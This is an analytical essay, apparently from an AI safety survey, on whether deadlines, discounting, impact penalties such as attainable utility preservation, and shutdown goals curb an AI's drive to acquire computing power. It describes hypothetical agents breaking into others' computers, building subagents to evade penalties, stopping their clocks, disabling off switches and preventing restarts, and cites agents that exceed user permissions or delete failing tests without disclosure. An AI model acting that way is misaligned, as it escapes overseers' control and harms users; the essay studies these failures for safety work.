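For a long task, hurrying can increase the demand for resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives tumors to every living person, because testing millions of compounds on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure. If the research would otherwise take 30 years, resources that make it ten times faster can take up to 27 years to acquire without delaying the cure. Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would take the request so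 literally, and reports that the language model GPT-4o rejected the plan when he asked about it. That is a reason to doubt that an AI would end up with a fast cure as its only goal, but the plan would still serve that goal if it did.

An agent in a hurry may even do best to wait for better computers. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, consider researchers with a fixed budget at a time when the speed it can buy doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's computer and the researchers wait s months before buying one, they finish after

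s + N · 2^(−s/18) months

This is smallest when s = 26 · ln(N/26), where 26 is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. A calculation that would take less than 26 months therefore finishes earliest if the researchers start now. One that would take 41.2 months finishes about three months sooner if they wait a year before buying a computer. *Simulations* (2012) uses the same model and warns that Moore's law, the trend behind the doubling, is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Both calculations assume that nobody upgrades the computer partway through. An agent that could upgrade would start immediately and would want the faster computer just as much.

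### After the milk arrives

Once the agent has delivered the milk, checking no longer keeps anyone waiting. The agent may suspect that it brought cream, or that it hallucinated the trip, and it would still be worth correcting the mistake tomorrow because late milk is better than none. It can therefore begin over-verifying as soon as it has made the delivery. The words "as soon as possible" affect the order in which the agent does things, but they don't set a time after which it has nothing left to do. (Gallow needs the errand only to show that some desires give no reason to hoard. He accepts that such examples put no pressure on the claim that most agents are *likely* to do so.)

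One proposed fix is to state a time window, such as "deliver a quart of milk within the next ten minutes". After ten minutes, the agent can't turn a failure into a success, so checking is worthless. It may be worthless even earlier. If a trip takes six minutes, the agent must discover a mistake by the fourth minute to have time for a second trip, but the milk doesn't arrive until the sixth. With a 20-minute window, checks would be useful from the sixth minute to the fourteenth. A designer who wants no checking after delivery therefore needs a window shorter than two trips, which leaves little time for a queue at the store.

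A deadline does not keep an agent with an open-ended goal from seeking as many resources as it can use. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday wants every machine it can put to use by then. The wiki entry *task goal* accordingly defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Its example of a goal that fails this test comes from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. A noon deadline might not have prevented the flood, because the broomstick could have caused it before noon.

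### How a deadline can increase demand

Suppose a calculation would take 30 days on the agent's only computer. Other computers can share the work perfectly, but getting them takes a day. The agent's own computer does one day's work in the meantime, which leaves 29 days' work for the rest of the period.

| Time until the deadline | Computers needed, including the agent's own |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 |
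| 10 days | 4 |
| 3 days | 15 |
| 2 days | 29 |
| 25 hours | 696 |
| 24 hours | No number is enough |

The agent wants the most computers when its deadline is just long enough for them to be useful. A designer who shortens a deadline to limit how many computers an agent seeks may therefore make it seek more. Short deadlines are safer when the agent can easily finish the task with what it already has, or when it has no chance of getting more in time. The second condition is hard to guarantee, because an agent that sees even a small chance of getting the computers faster has a reason to try.

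Repeating a deadline restores some of the reasons for long-term investment, but it also gives an agent more to lose by taking risks. Suppose an agent wants 32 paperclips every year for 50 years, and each year's batch has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Equipment that prevented nine tenths of the failures would save an expected 0.45 of a batch over the 50 years, compared with 0.009 for an agent with only one year to fill. But the agent would have little reason to seize other people's computers just to recount the first year's paperclips. If seizing them carried even a one-in-a-million chance of the agent's destruction, the expected loss would be about 49 millionths of a batch, far more than the billionth it could gain from further checks after the first seven.

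### After the deadline

Once its deadline has passed, an agent gains nothing by either continuing or stopping, so its goal doesn't determine which it will do. The same is true of a satisficer that has met its threshold.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that myopic agents, which care only about the near future, are more likely than others to "give up" a kind of power once they are "done with it". This is probably true because they have no later use for it, but that alone doesn't give them a reason to hand it back, so the agent with 696 computers may leave them running.

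Programs that the agent has started can be a bigger problem. Suppose it writes a program to spread the calculation across the other computers. Adding an instruction to stop at the deadline takes a moment that the agent could spend on the calculation, and nothing that happens after the deadline matters to its goal. The agent therefore has a slight reason to leave the instruction out. If the program has an open-ended goal of its own, it may keep acquiring computers long after the deadline.

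Designers would have to arrange for the agent and its programs to stop. The deadline makes this easier in one respect, because an agent that cares about nothing after Friday has no reason to resist being switched off on Saturday, although it may have a strong reason to resist on Thursday.

The agent may also interfere with the deadline itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions that an AI could find ways to stop and start its internal clock. If the goal depends on what the clock reads, the agent can stop it at 11:59 and take as long as it likes. Even when the goal depends on the actual time, the agent can doubt that the clock is right. If on Friday afternoon it assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to noon not having come yet, another check is worth a billionth of what it would have been worth in the morning. The agent could therefore go on over-verifying, though even a very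 small downside to checking would stop it.

### When an investment pays under discounting

An agent that discounts exponentially never reaches a date after which nothing matters. It values a unit of output at time t at 2^(−t/h), where h is its half-life. Suppose it produces output at a constant rate forever, and call the total discounted value of this output V. It could instead halt for a time d to acquire computers and then produce k times as much forever. This gives it k times the original stream of output, starting d later, which is worth k · 2^(−d/h) · V. The investment pays when

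k · 2^(−d/h) > 1, or equivalently d < h · log₂ k

If the computers multiply output by ten, the agent should invest in them as long as they start working within 3.3 half-lives. So an agent with a half-life of one day will stop everything else to get computers it can use within about three days.

Few investments require an agent to divert all of its output. If it diverts only a fraction f while it waits, the condition becomes d < h · log₂(1 + (k − 1)/f), which allows longer delays.

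| Output is multiplied by | Longest worthwhile wait if all output halts | Longest worthwhile wait if the agent diverts 1 per cent of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 half-life | 6.7 half-lives |
| 10 | 3.3 half-lives | 9.8 half-lives |
| 1,000 | 10 half-lives | 16.6 half-lives |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 half-lives | 26.6 half-lives |

Steep discounting rules out slow ways of acquiring computers but not fast ones. Even an enormous improvement justifies only a moderately longer wait. For an agent whose discounting has a half-life of one day, two years is about 730 half-lives. If it had to halt its output for that long to build a data center, the data center would have to multiply its output by about 10²²⁰ to make up for the delay. But if it could rent or break into computers within an hour, they would only have to raise its output by more than about 3 per cent to be worth an hour's lost output.

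Steep time discounting can also make harmful methods more attractive. Omohundro's chess robot could save up for a processor or steal time on someone else's. If saving up takes two weeks and breaking in takes an hour, a robot that values output half as much for each day of delay has much more reason to break in. The threat of later punishment will hardly deter it. If it were shut down in 30 days, it would lose only about a billionth (2⁻³⁰) of the value it places on its future output, while a patient robot would lose nearly all of it.

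Discounting restricts an agent more if it also has a satiable goal. In the earlier example, a workshop makes 32 good paperclips with a probability of 99 per cent. Preparation can at best raise this to certainty, which justifies a delay of at most h · log₂(1/0.99), where h is the agent's discounting half-life. For a half-life of one day, this is about 21 minutes. Checking the paperclips after they are made delays nothing, so the agent can still check them excessively, as a patient agent might. If the checks use resources that the agent discounts at the same rate, the value of checking and the value of those resources fall together, so it still has reason to make about as many checks as a patient agent.

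### Two footnotes in Bostrom's paper

Bostrom uses the same reasoning in a footnote to argue that discounting does not end an agent's expansion into space. He considers an agent that discounts future resources exponentially, but whose resources cannot grow exponentially because of the speed of light. The present value of later gains falls towards zero, but he argues that the present cost of launching a probe 100 million years from now shrinks by the same discount factor, "modulo a constant factor". In the preceding footnote, however, he says that a very high discount rate "strongly discourages investment".

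The two remarks are compatible. Suppose a probe launched at time t costs c and brings a gain g after a further time L. Its value to the agent today is

2^(−t/h) · (g · 2^(−L/h) − c)

The launch date affects only the first factor, which is always positive, so it can't turn a good investment into a bad one. Bostrom is right that an agent that finds a probe worthwhile now will find the same kind of probe worthwhile in 100 million years. But the constant factor he mentions in passing, 2^(−L/h), determines whether the agent will ever launch one.

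At half the speed of light, a probe takes eight years to reach a star four light years away. If an agent's discounting halves the value of a reward for every 100 years of delay, eight years multiplies that value by about 0.95, so the delay hardly matters. With a half-life of one year the factor is 1/256, and with a half-life of one day it is about 10⁻⁸⁸⁰. An agent with a one-day half-life would not launch the probe for any gain that a star could provide.

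The factor is also constant only if the delay is constant. An agent that values paperclips wherever they are can launch each new probe from the edge of its territory, so the next star is always about as close as the last one. But Bostrom attaches the footnote to his discussion of an agent that cares only about its home planet. Resources elsewhere help this agent only if they send something back, such as the result of a calculation. If probes travel at half the speed of light and results return at the speed of light, computers R light years away produce their first benefit after at least 3R years. Suppose that each probe's results, when they arrive, are worth a million times the resources used to send it, and that the agent's half-life is 100 years. The agent will then wait at most 19.9 half-lives, or 1,990 years. Discounting therefore stops it from sending probes for this purpose further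 than about 660 light years, a limit far beyond the nearest stars.

### Discount factors near zero and near one

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, usually express discounting as a factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The weight halves every step when γ is 0.5 and about every 69 steps when γ is 0.99. An agent with γ = 0 values only the next reward.

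*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how often it is best for an agent to seek power, defined roughly as the ability to achieve many different goals. In its main example, going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have on the left, plus some more. If the reward for each position is drawn from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be best when the discount factor γ is 0. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, going right is best for more reward functions than going left, so the result applies even to agents that discount the future steeply. However, it requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, and it doesn't measure how much an agent would sacrifice to go right.

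Their result about avoiding shutdown applies to many more environments, but they prove it for γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. They also show that an action which gains power at γ = 1 still gains power when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether such actions are usually best when γ is close to 1, and they only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources. These results are therefore weak evidence that even patient agents would acquire computing hardware, and they give little reason to expect a very impatient agent to do so.

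How much power a position gives an agent also depends on γ. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two positions in one step each way, the positions differ in power by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the difference is at most 0.01, so a reversible move hardly affects a patient agent's power, but it can greatly affect an impatient agent's. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) considers both extremes. When γ = 0 and actions have predictable results, the move that gains the most power leads to the position with the most immediate successors. When γ = 1 and the agent can stay where it is, no move is expected to increase its power, since it already has unlimited time to go anywhere it can reach.

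In one of Turner's examples, with γ = 0.12, the best path goes through the less powerful of two positions about 91 per cent of the time. He suggests that greedier agents might accumulate short-term power, and patient agents long-term power. This fits the calculation above, in which an impatient agent still wants computers if it can use them soon.

An agent that cares only about its next step (γ = 0) may still have a use for computation. In these models, the world stays still while the agent decides what to do, so the agent could run a very long calculation to find out which next position has the highest reward without losing anything. In the real world, time passes while the agent thinks, so the usefulness of more computation depends on how long a step is. If a step lasts a day, the agent can rent computers in the morning and use them in the afternoon.

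Some forms of discounting become less steep over time. Under power discounting, a reward at time t has a weight of t^(−β), so the half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight, grows as the agent gets older. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a simulation with β = 1.01, for which the half-life is roughly the agent's age. Given a choice between an instant reward and a delayed one, the agent behaved completely myopically for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two, and eventually always followed the far-sighted policy. A test that covered only the first 100 steps would have given no sign of this later behavior.

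## Goals that penalize resource use or effects on the world

For an impatient agent, the only drawback of acquiring resources is the time it takes. A designer can also add a penalty to the agent's goal for using resources or affecting the world. This penalty stays the same however cheap computers become. How much it restrains the agent depends on exactly what is penalized and on how the benefits grow as the agent computes more.

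### A price on resources

Suppose that R units of computing power bring an agent a benefit of 1 − e^(−R), and that its goal subtracts λ for every unit. A little more computing power adds benefit at a rate of e^(−R) per unit, so the agent should stop acquiring it when this rate has fallen to λ. That happens at

R = ln(1/λ)

At λ = 0.01, the best amount for the agent is 4.6 units. At λ = 0.000001, it is 13.8 units, so making the penalty ten thousand times smaller only triples the best amount. When λ is 1 or more, the best amount is zero.

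If the benefit equals R, the agent wants as much as it can get when λ is below 1 and nothing when λ is above 1, so no value of λ makes it prefer exactly five units.

| Benefit of R units | Best amount at λ = 0.01 | Best amount at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−R) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 1 if R is at least 50, otherwise 0 | 50 | 50 |
| ln(1 + R) | 99 | 999 |
| √R | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| R | All there is | All there is |

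Some defenders of the convergence claim exempt an agent only if its goals are all tasks in the bounded sense described earlier and its objective also includes an impact penalty, a term that subtracts value for changes the agent makes to the world. The first and last rows of the table show why one of these properties may not be enough. Without a penalty, an agent with a bounded benefit always gains a little from more computing power, so it keeps acquiring more, as in over-verification. If the benefit is unbounded, it can grow large enough to outweigh any penalty.

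If the benefit always lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing incurs no penalty, the agent will never accept a total penalty above 1. At a penalty of λ = 0.01 per unit, it will therefore never take more than 100 units, however the benefit varies between 0 and 1.

Taken as a strict rule, the claim is too strong. An agent with the benefit ln(1 + R) has an open-ended goal and still stops at 99 units. Even an agent with the benefit R stops if the penalty grows fast enough, for example at 50 units if the penalty is 0.01R². What matters is whether more computing power eventually adds more to the penalty than to the benefit. But a designer who doesn't know how the benefit grows would be wise to want both properties. (Whether most possible goals lack them is a separate question.)

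### Whose computation counts

Suppose a task is worth 1 to the agent and takes 10 units of computation on its own processor. It could instead hire a contractor whose system would use 1,000 units, and the agent would then use only 0.1 units to write the instructions. The penalty is 0.01 per unit.

If only the agent's own computation counts, the agent is penalized 0.1 for doing the task itself and 0.001 for hiring the contractor. It therefore hires the contractor, and the penalty has increased the total amount of computation a hundredfold.

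If the contractor's computation also counts, hiring carries a penalty of 10 and the agent does the work itself. But the designer then needs a rule for whose computation to include. Copies of the agent and paid contractors are easy cases, but a company that builds a data center after reading the agent's forecasts is a harder one. In *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong describes identifying subagents in general as "a very tricky unsolved problem" and suspects that nobody can solve it. He was discussing a different penalty, but penalizing delegated computation also requires a definition of a subagent.

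Penalizing all the computation in the world avoids the problem of definition but creates a worse one. If the agent saves 1,000 units by switching off other people's computers, it gains 10, which is ten times what its task is worth. It might even benefit from more computing power to help it break into them. The designer could instead penalize only the increase over what the world would have used if the agent had done nothing. Switching off computers would then bring no gain by itself, but the agent could still use 1,000 units without penalty by switching off 1,000 somewhere else. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalize both increases and decreases on each computer separately, which would make it a penalty for changing the world rather than for using computation.

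### Comparing the world with and without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an early general design for such a penalty. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μI

where u measures success at its task, I is its impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They require u to have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that it can't accept a huge impact in exchange for a huge success. Their design therefore has both of the properties discussed above.

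Measuring an AI's impact requires a baseline to compare the world against. "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, the paper suggests starting the AI with a signal that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI then compares its predictions for the world in which the signal got through with those for the world in which it was blocked.

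Every action changes the position of some atoms, so the comparison has to leave out unimportant differences. One proposal describes the world by a list of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for these facts, the impact is

I = max over V of |P(V, given that the AI is on) − P(V, given that it is off)|

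The hope is that no AI could gain great power without changing some of the facts. For instance, an AI that bought up data centers would probably affect share prices. Nobody has to measure the facts, because the AI calculates the penalty from its own predictions.

This formula looks too weak as a measure of impact. Suppose a million sets of values are equally likely with the AI off, and a million entirely different ones are equally likely with it on. Turning on the AI then replaces every possible set of values, but no single probability changes by more than one in a million. Adding up the sizes of all the changes would detect this. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

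They also say that the list can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, which depends too directly on whether the AI is on, but could include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. So the penalty deliberately ignores computation on the AI's existing hardware and applies only when the AI's demand for power becomes noticeable from outside.

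Setting μ is also difficult. A designer could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might take the AI past useful behavior to dangerous behavior. The agent with the benefit R is the simplest example, since it seeks no R at λ = 1.001 and as much R as it can get at λ = 0.999. By contrast, the agent with the benefit 1 − e^(−R) seeks only about a hundredth of a unit at λ = 0.99.

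A low-impact AI could also be too cautious to be useful. For example, deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth would have an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution uses two AIs to aim a laser at the asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other calculates the vertical one. Each AI's goal covers only the case in which the other AI is off. The laser would miss in that case, so each AI can give the correct coordinate without expecting any impact. This fails if the AIs can observe each other.

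### Losing the ability to reach a state

A second approach bases the penalty on what the agent can still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with a robot that would break a vase by taking the shortest path across a room. Breaking the vase is irreversible, but so is breaking eggs for an omelette, and a strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid both, however much anyone wanted the omelette. They therefore use a penalty instead, so that a large reward for the omelette can justify breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shorter path can't justify breaking the vase.

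The reachability of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already at y, and it shrinks by a constant factor for each step the agent needs to get there. If the agent can never get there, it is 0. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states:

d = (1/N) · Σ over states y of max(reachability of y from the baseline − reachability of y from the current state, 0)

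where N is the number of states. An agent that breaks a hundred vases loses access to more states than one that breaks a single vase, so it pays a larger penalty.

Relative reachability penalizes an agent only for losing options, so an agent that acquires a data center and can still do everything it could do before incurs no penalty. The penalty can discourage the acquisition only if acquiring the data center uses up or destroys something. If an agent has no other penalty, additional computation may be as useful to it as it would be with no penalty at all.

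Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. In another, a belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The table shows the results for the version of the penalty that also gives some weight to reversible changes.

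| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible | The agent saves the vase |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent saves the vase, collects the reward and puts it back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent saves the vase |

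In the middle row, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The baseline in the last row, stepwise inaction, avoids this by penalizing each action only once. But it needs a sensible definition of doing nothing. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty relative to that baseline.

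The experiments demonstrate incentives more than they test safety. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths for each penalty and kept the one that worked best by the designer's true standards, which would be harder to measure in the real world. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

### Changing the ability to reach other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner developed, counts gains as well as losses. The designer gives the agent a main reward and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each auxiliary function i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could achieve by that function's standards after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximizes

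main reward − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) heavily penalizes actions that make the agent much better at achieving most goals. If the convergence claim is true, acquiring extra computing power has this effect, so the usefulness that would lead other agents to seek computers gives an AUP agent a reason not to.

How well this works depends on whether the computers are always available. Suppose the workshop that makes 32 paperclips with a probability of 99 per cent could reach certainty by renting a data center, a gain of 0.01. Suppose also that each auxiliary goal is worth 1 to the agent without the data center and 2 with it, and that the penalty weight λ is 0.67 and the discount factor is 0.996, as in Turner's gridworld experiments. If the offer is now or never, renting raises every auxiliary value from 1 to 2, so the penalty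 is 0.67 and the agent declines. If the data center is for rent at every step, an agent that does nothing now can still rent it one step later, so its auxiliary values are already about 2 × 0.996 = 1.992. Renting now raises them only to 2, so the penalty is about 0.005 and the agent accepts.

Turner recognized the general problem, which he illustrated with an agent that can disable its off switch. His remedy is to compare what the agent could achieve if it acted and then did nothing for several steps with what it could achieve if it did nothing from the start. This works for the off switch because the chance to disable it soon passes, but not for a data center that will still be for rent in nine steps. AUP therefore penalizes an agent much more for seizing a rare opportunity to get computers than for using a common one.

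Five gridworlds each tested whether the agent would make a different mistake, such as pushing a crate into a corner or walking into a person. AUP with 30 random auxiliary functions avoided all five mistakes, while an ordinary learning agent avoided two. A version of AUP that counted only losses of ability disabled the off switch, as relative reachability did, because staying on doesn't reduce what an agent can achieve. This result supports counting gains in ability too, although the gridworlds contained no computers to acquire.

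Turner and his colleagues then tried a larger environment, SafeLife, based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent's task is to create or remove certain cells. The hidden safety score measures how much the agent disturbs green cells, which are not part of its reward. AUP used a single auxiliary reward function, which a neural network produced after 100,000 steps of random exploration. Most training runs lasted five million steps.

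| Task | Reward compared with an ordinary agent | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, few green cells | Higher | 28 per cent |
| Removing cells | Similar | About 75 per cent |
| Creating cells, many green cells | Lower | 63 per cent |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 111 per cent | 39 per cent |

A simpler agent that was penalized for every difference from the starting state often had fewer side effects than AUP in the first three tasks, where little changes by itself. In the fourth, it usually earned no reward, again showing that a starting-state baseline works badly in a changing world. With a large enough λ, the AUP agent stopped moving. The results in the table come from the same levels the agents had trained on. In a separate test on the first task, with a new level for each attempt, AUP still had fewer side effects than the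 ordinary agent.

### Side effects of language-model agents

These experiments date from around 2018 to 2022, and their agents were tiny by present standards. AUP is still a starting point for newer proposals, such as the one in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). But much of the recent empirical work on side effects examines whether language models that use software tools make changes their users didn't authorize.

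*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes reports of agents damaging files. In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't measure how often agents cause damage. But they suggest that the agents often failed to notice the damage and so couldn't take it into account.

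*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks that each explicitly limit what the agent may change. Anything the agent writes outside those limits counts as collateral damage, even if the agent completes the task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) grades actions in more detail. In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in one file. The agent also tidies the file, changes a setting that affects the whole team, and deletes two failing tests without mentioning it. The grader records whether each change was necessary, whether the agent disclosed it, and how easily someone could reverse it.

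Both works define side effects by what a user has allowed, while AUP with random goals is designed to work without information about what people want. Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful if it is completely independent of human values. If she is right, permission is a reasonable thing to measure. It is also a clear test for computation, since an agent that rents a server without permission has exceeded its task however small the physical effect. But a benchmark only detects such behavior. For additional computation to be counterproductive for an agent, the agent would have to value staying within what the user has allowed.

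### Restoring, freezing and delegating

Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes how penalties of this kind could go wrong in a very capable agent. An AI that cures cancer with as little impact as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged, or alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had done nothing. It might also spread across galaxies to keep everything as close as possible to its expected state, in which case a penalty meant to limit the AI would create an almost unlimited demand for resources.

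An agent would freeze the world in this way only if some penalty remained for it to remove and the machinery it built added less to the penalty than it removed. Filling other galaxies with machines is itself a large change, so a measure that covers those galaxies should discourage it. Stepwise inaction also helps, because the agent can't reduce a penalty it has already incurred, though it can still try to reduce later ones. Arbital gives the example of an AI that sets up a weather-control system so that its future actions won't disturb the weather.

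AUP measures what the agent itself could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that it therefore protects the agent's own options, not those of other agents. The paper proposes putting a constraint against harming others first and letting the agent pursue its objective only within that constraint.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent can undermine AUP by building another agent. Suppose it builds a robot that shares its main goal. The robot collects data centers but prevents its maker from using them, so the maker's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals is exactly what it would be if the maker had done nothing. The maker then incurs no further penalty, even though a great deal of computing power now serves its goal.

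Armstrong argues that penalizing the agent for building the robot isn't enough, because that penalty must exceed the total the agent would incur without the robot, and the agent incurs no further penalty once the robot exists. If building the robot incurs a penalty of 0.5 and avoids a penalty of 0.01 at every later step, the avoided penalties equal the initial one after 50 steps. It may be better to penalize gains in the agent's ability to achieve its *main* goal, which a robot working on that goal can hardly avoid increasing, but it is then hard to let the agent make ordinary progress. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is harder to evade by building a robot because it compares states of the world, and a data center affects the world whoever controls it.

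Measuring an AI's impact against what would happen if it did nothing can fail when another AI serves as a backup. If two AIs have the same task and each would do all of it if the other failed, each can calculate that its own impact is almost zero, however much they do together. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this problem.

### When caution requires more computation

An agent that wants to avoid side effects needs computation to predict them. Calculating the penalty can also take a lot of computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say isn't practical beyond gridworlds. SafeLife has billions of states, which would mean more than 10¹⁸ pairs. AUP uses only a few auxiliary goals, but the agent still has to learn how well it could achieve each one.

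Uncertainty about the world adds to the demand. Suppose a plan is worth 1 to an agent, but has a probability p of causing a side effect of size S. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent can acquire computers that will predict for certain whether the side effect will happen, and acquiring them has an impact of C. If each unit of impact costs μ, carrying out the plan without a forecast is worth 1 − pμS. With a forecast, the agent can carry out the plan only when it is harmless. As long as μS is greater than 1, the forecast is worth the smaller of 1 − p and p(μS − 1). If μS is less than 1, the forecast is worth nothing, because the agent would accept the side effect anyway. The agent should acquire the computers when

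min(1 − p, p(μS − 1)) > μC

For example, let p = 0.01, S = 100 and C = 0.5.

| μ | What the agent does without a forecast | Value of the forecast | Penalty for acquiring the computers | Does it acquire them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Carries out the plan | 0 | 0.005 | No |
| 0.1 | Carries out the plan | 0.09 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Carries out the plan | 0.49 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1.5 | Nothing | 0.99 | 0.75 | Yes |
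| 3 | Nothing | 0.99 | 1.5 | No |

The agent has no use for the computers when μ, the weight it gives to side effects, is below 0.02, and it won't risk acquiring them when μ is above 1.98. Between those values, it acquires them because side effects are penalized. If a designer starts at μ = 3 and gradually lowers it, the agent's first action will be to acquire computers, because it would not carry out the plan without a forecast until μ fell below 1.

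Such a range exists whenever C is less than p(1 − p)S, which is close to the expected side effect when p is small. If acquiring the computers has more impact than the side effects they could prevent, the agent won't acquire them at any value of μ. Here the limit is 0.99, so a C of 1 would deter it. But if the agent already owns the computers, C is close to zero and it should use them for every forecast that could change its decision.

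Some of those forecasts would be about people, since many of an agent's effects depend on how people respond. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* lists modelling humans in maximum detail among the tendencies that designers should try to prevent, and an impact penalty may strengthen that tendency.

The demand for computation can also be endless if the penalty has no upper limit. Suppose disasters of size 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on. Each adds the same amount to the expected penalty, so after ruling one out, the agent has just as much reason to investigate the next. If the probabilities fall faster than the sizes grow, it can eventually stop. Arbital notes that an agent with one proposed penalty, whose denominator could come close to zero, would have spent all its effort on extremely unlikely impacts.

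A penalty for *predicted* impact can give an agent a reason to avoid computation, even when the computation uses up nothing the agent values. Suppose a storm will hit one of 1,000 towns, and anything the agent does will disturb the air enough to change which one. Without a forecast, each town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit whether or not the agent acts, so Armstrong and Levinstein's formula gives an impact of zero. With a perfect forecast, the agent knows that acting would move the storm from one town to another, and the formula gives an impact of 1. Forecasting can't lower a penalty that is already zero but could raise it, so the agent has a reason not to forecast.

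Armstrong and Levinstein intended the formula to ignore chaotic effects, so that an AI wouldn't be penalized if serving someone apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast happened to swing a close election. One concern raised on Arbital is that the same reasoning would allow an AI to release poisons as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. In another version of the penalty, the AI has to estimate what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would predict. The AI's own ignorance then no longer lowers the penalty, but making this estimate could take all the computing power it has.

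## Goals of inaction, shutdown or ignorance

A heavy enough impact penalty makes an agent do nothing. A designer could also make inaction the agent's final goal, or give it the goal of shutting down, staying ignorant or losing intelligence. Some of these goals call for a data center, though none of them seems to, and goals that sound alike can differ greatly in how much computation they call for.

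| Final goal | What more computation does for the agent |
|---|---|
| To take no action now | Useless, or harmful if thinking counts as acting |
| To be switched off once | Useful only if something stands between the agent and its off switch |
| To stay off for ever | Useful beforehand, to prevent a restart |
| That no copy of the agent ever runs | Useful for finding and destroying copies, although any extra computer might run one |
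| To perform fewer than N computing steps | Harmful if it takes the agent to N steps, but other machines' computation can still be useful |
| Not to know some fact | Harmful if it might reveal the fact, useful if it helps to avoid it |
| To be less intelligent | Harmful if it makes the agent more intelligent, useful for finding a lasting way to become less so |
| None, because all outcomes are equally good | Useless |

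### Stopping once and staying off

An agent that wants only to take no action now can't prepare to be inactive tomorrow, because preparing is an action. Tomorrow it will be in the same position, so it never acts. But an agent that wants to be inactive for as much of the future as possible will work for an hour today to save two hours of work later.

An agent that can reach its off switch can easily switch itself off once. Staying off is harder, because someone may turn it back on. If the chance of this is 1 in 100 each year, the agent has only a 37 per cent chance of staying off for a century. It could raise that chance by up to 63 percentage points by making a restart impossible before it switches off. Preventing a restart would not help an agent that only wants to be switched off once.

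An agent whose goal is to shut down needs very little computation to delete its own code, but people may have backups. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes an extreme case, in which an AI creates a subagent that takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure that nothing ever reactivates the AI by accident. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises a similar worry that an agent that must preserve its ability to shut down above all else could use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it would be able to shut down if asked.

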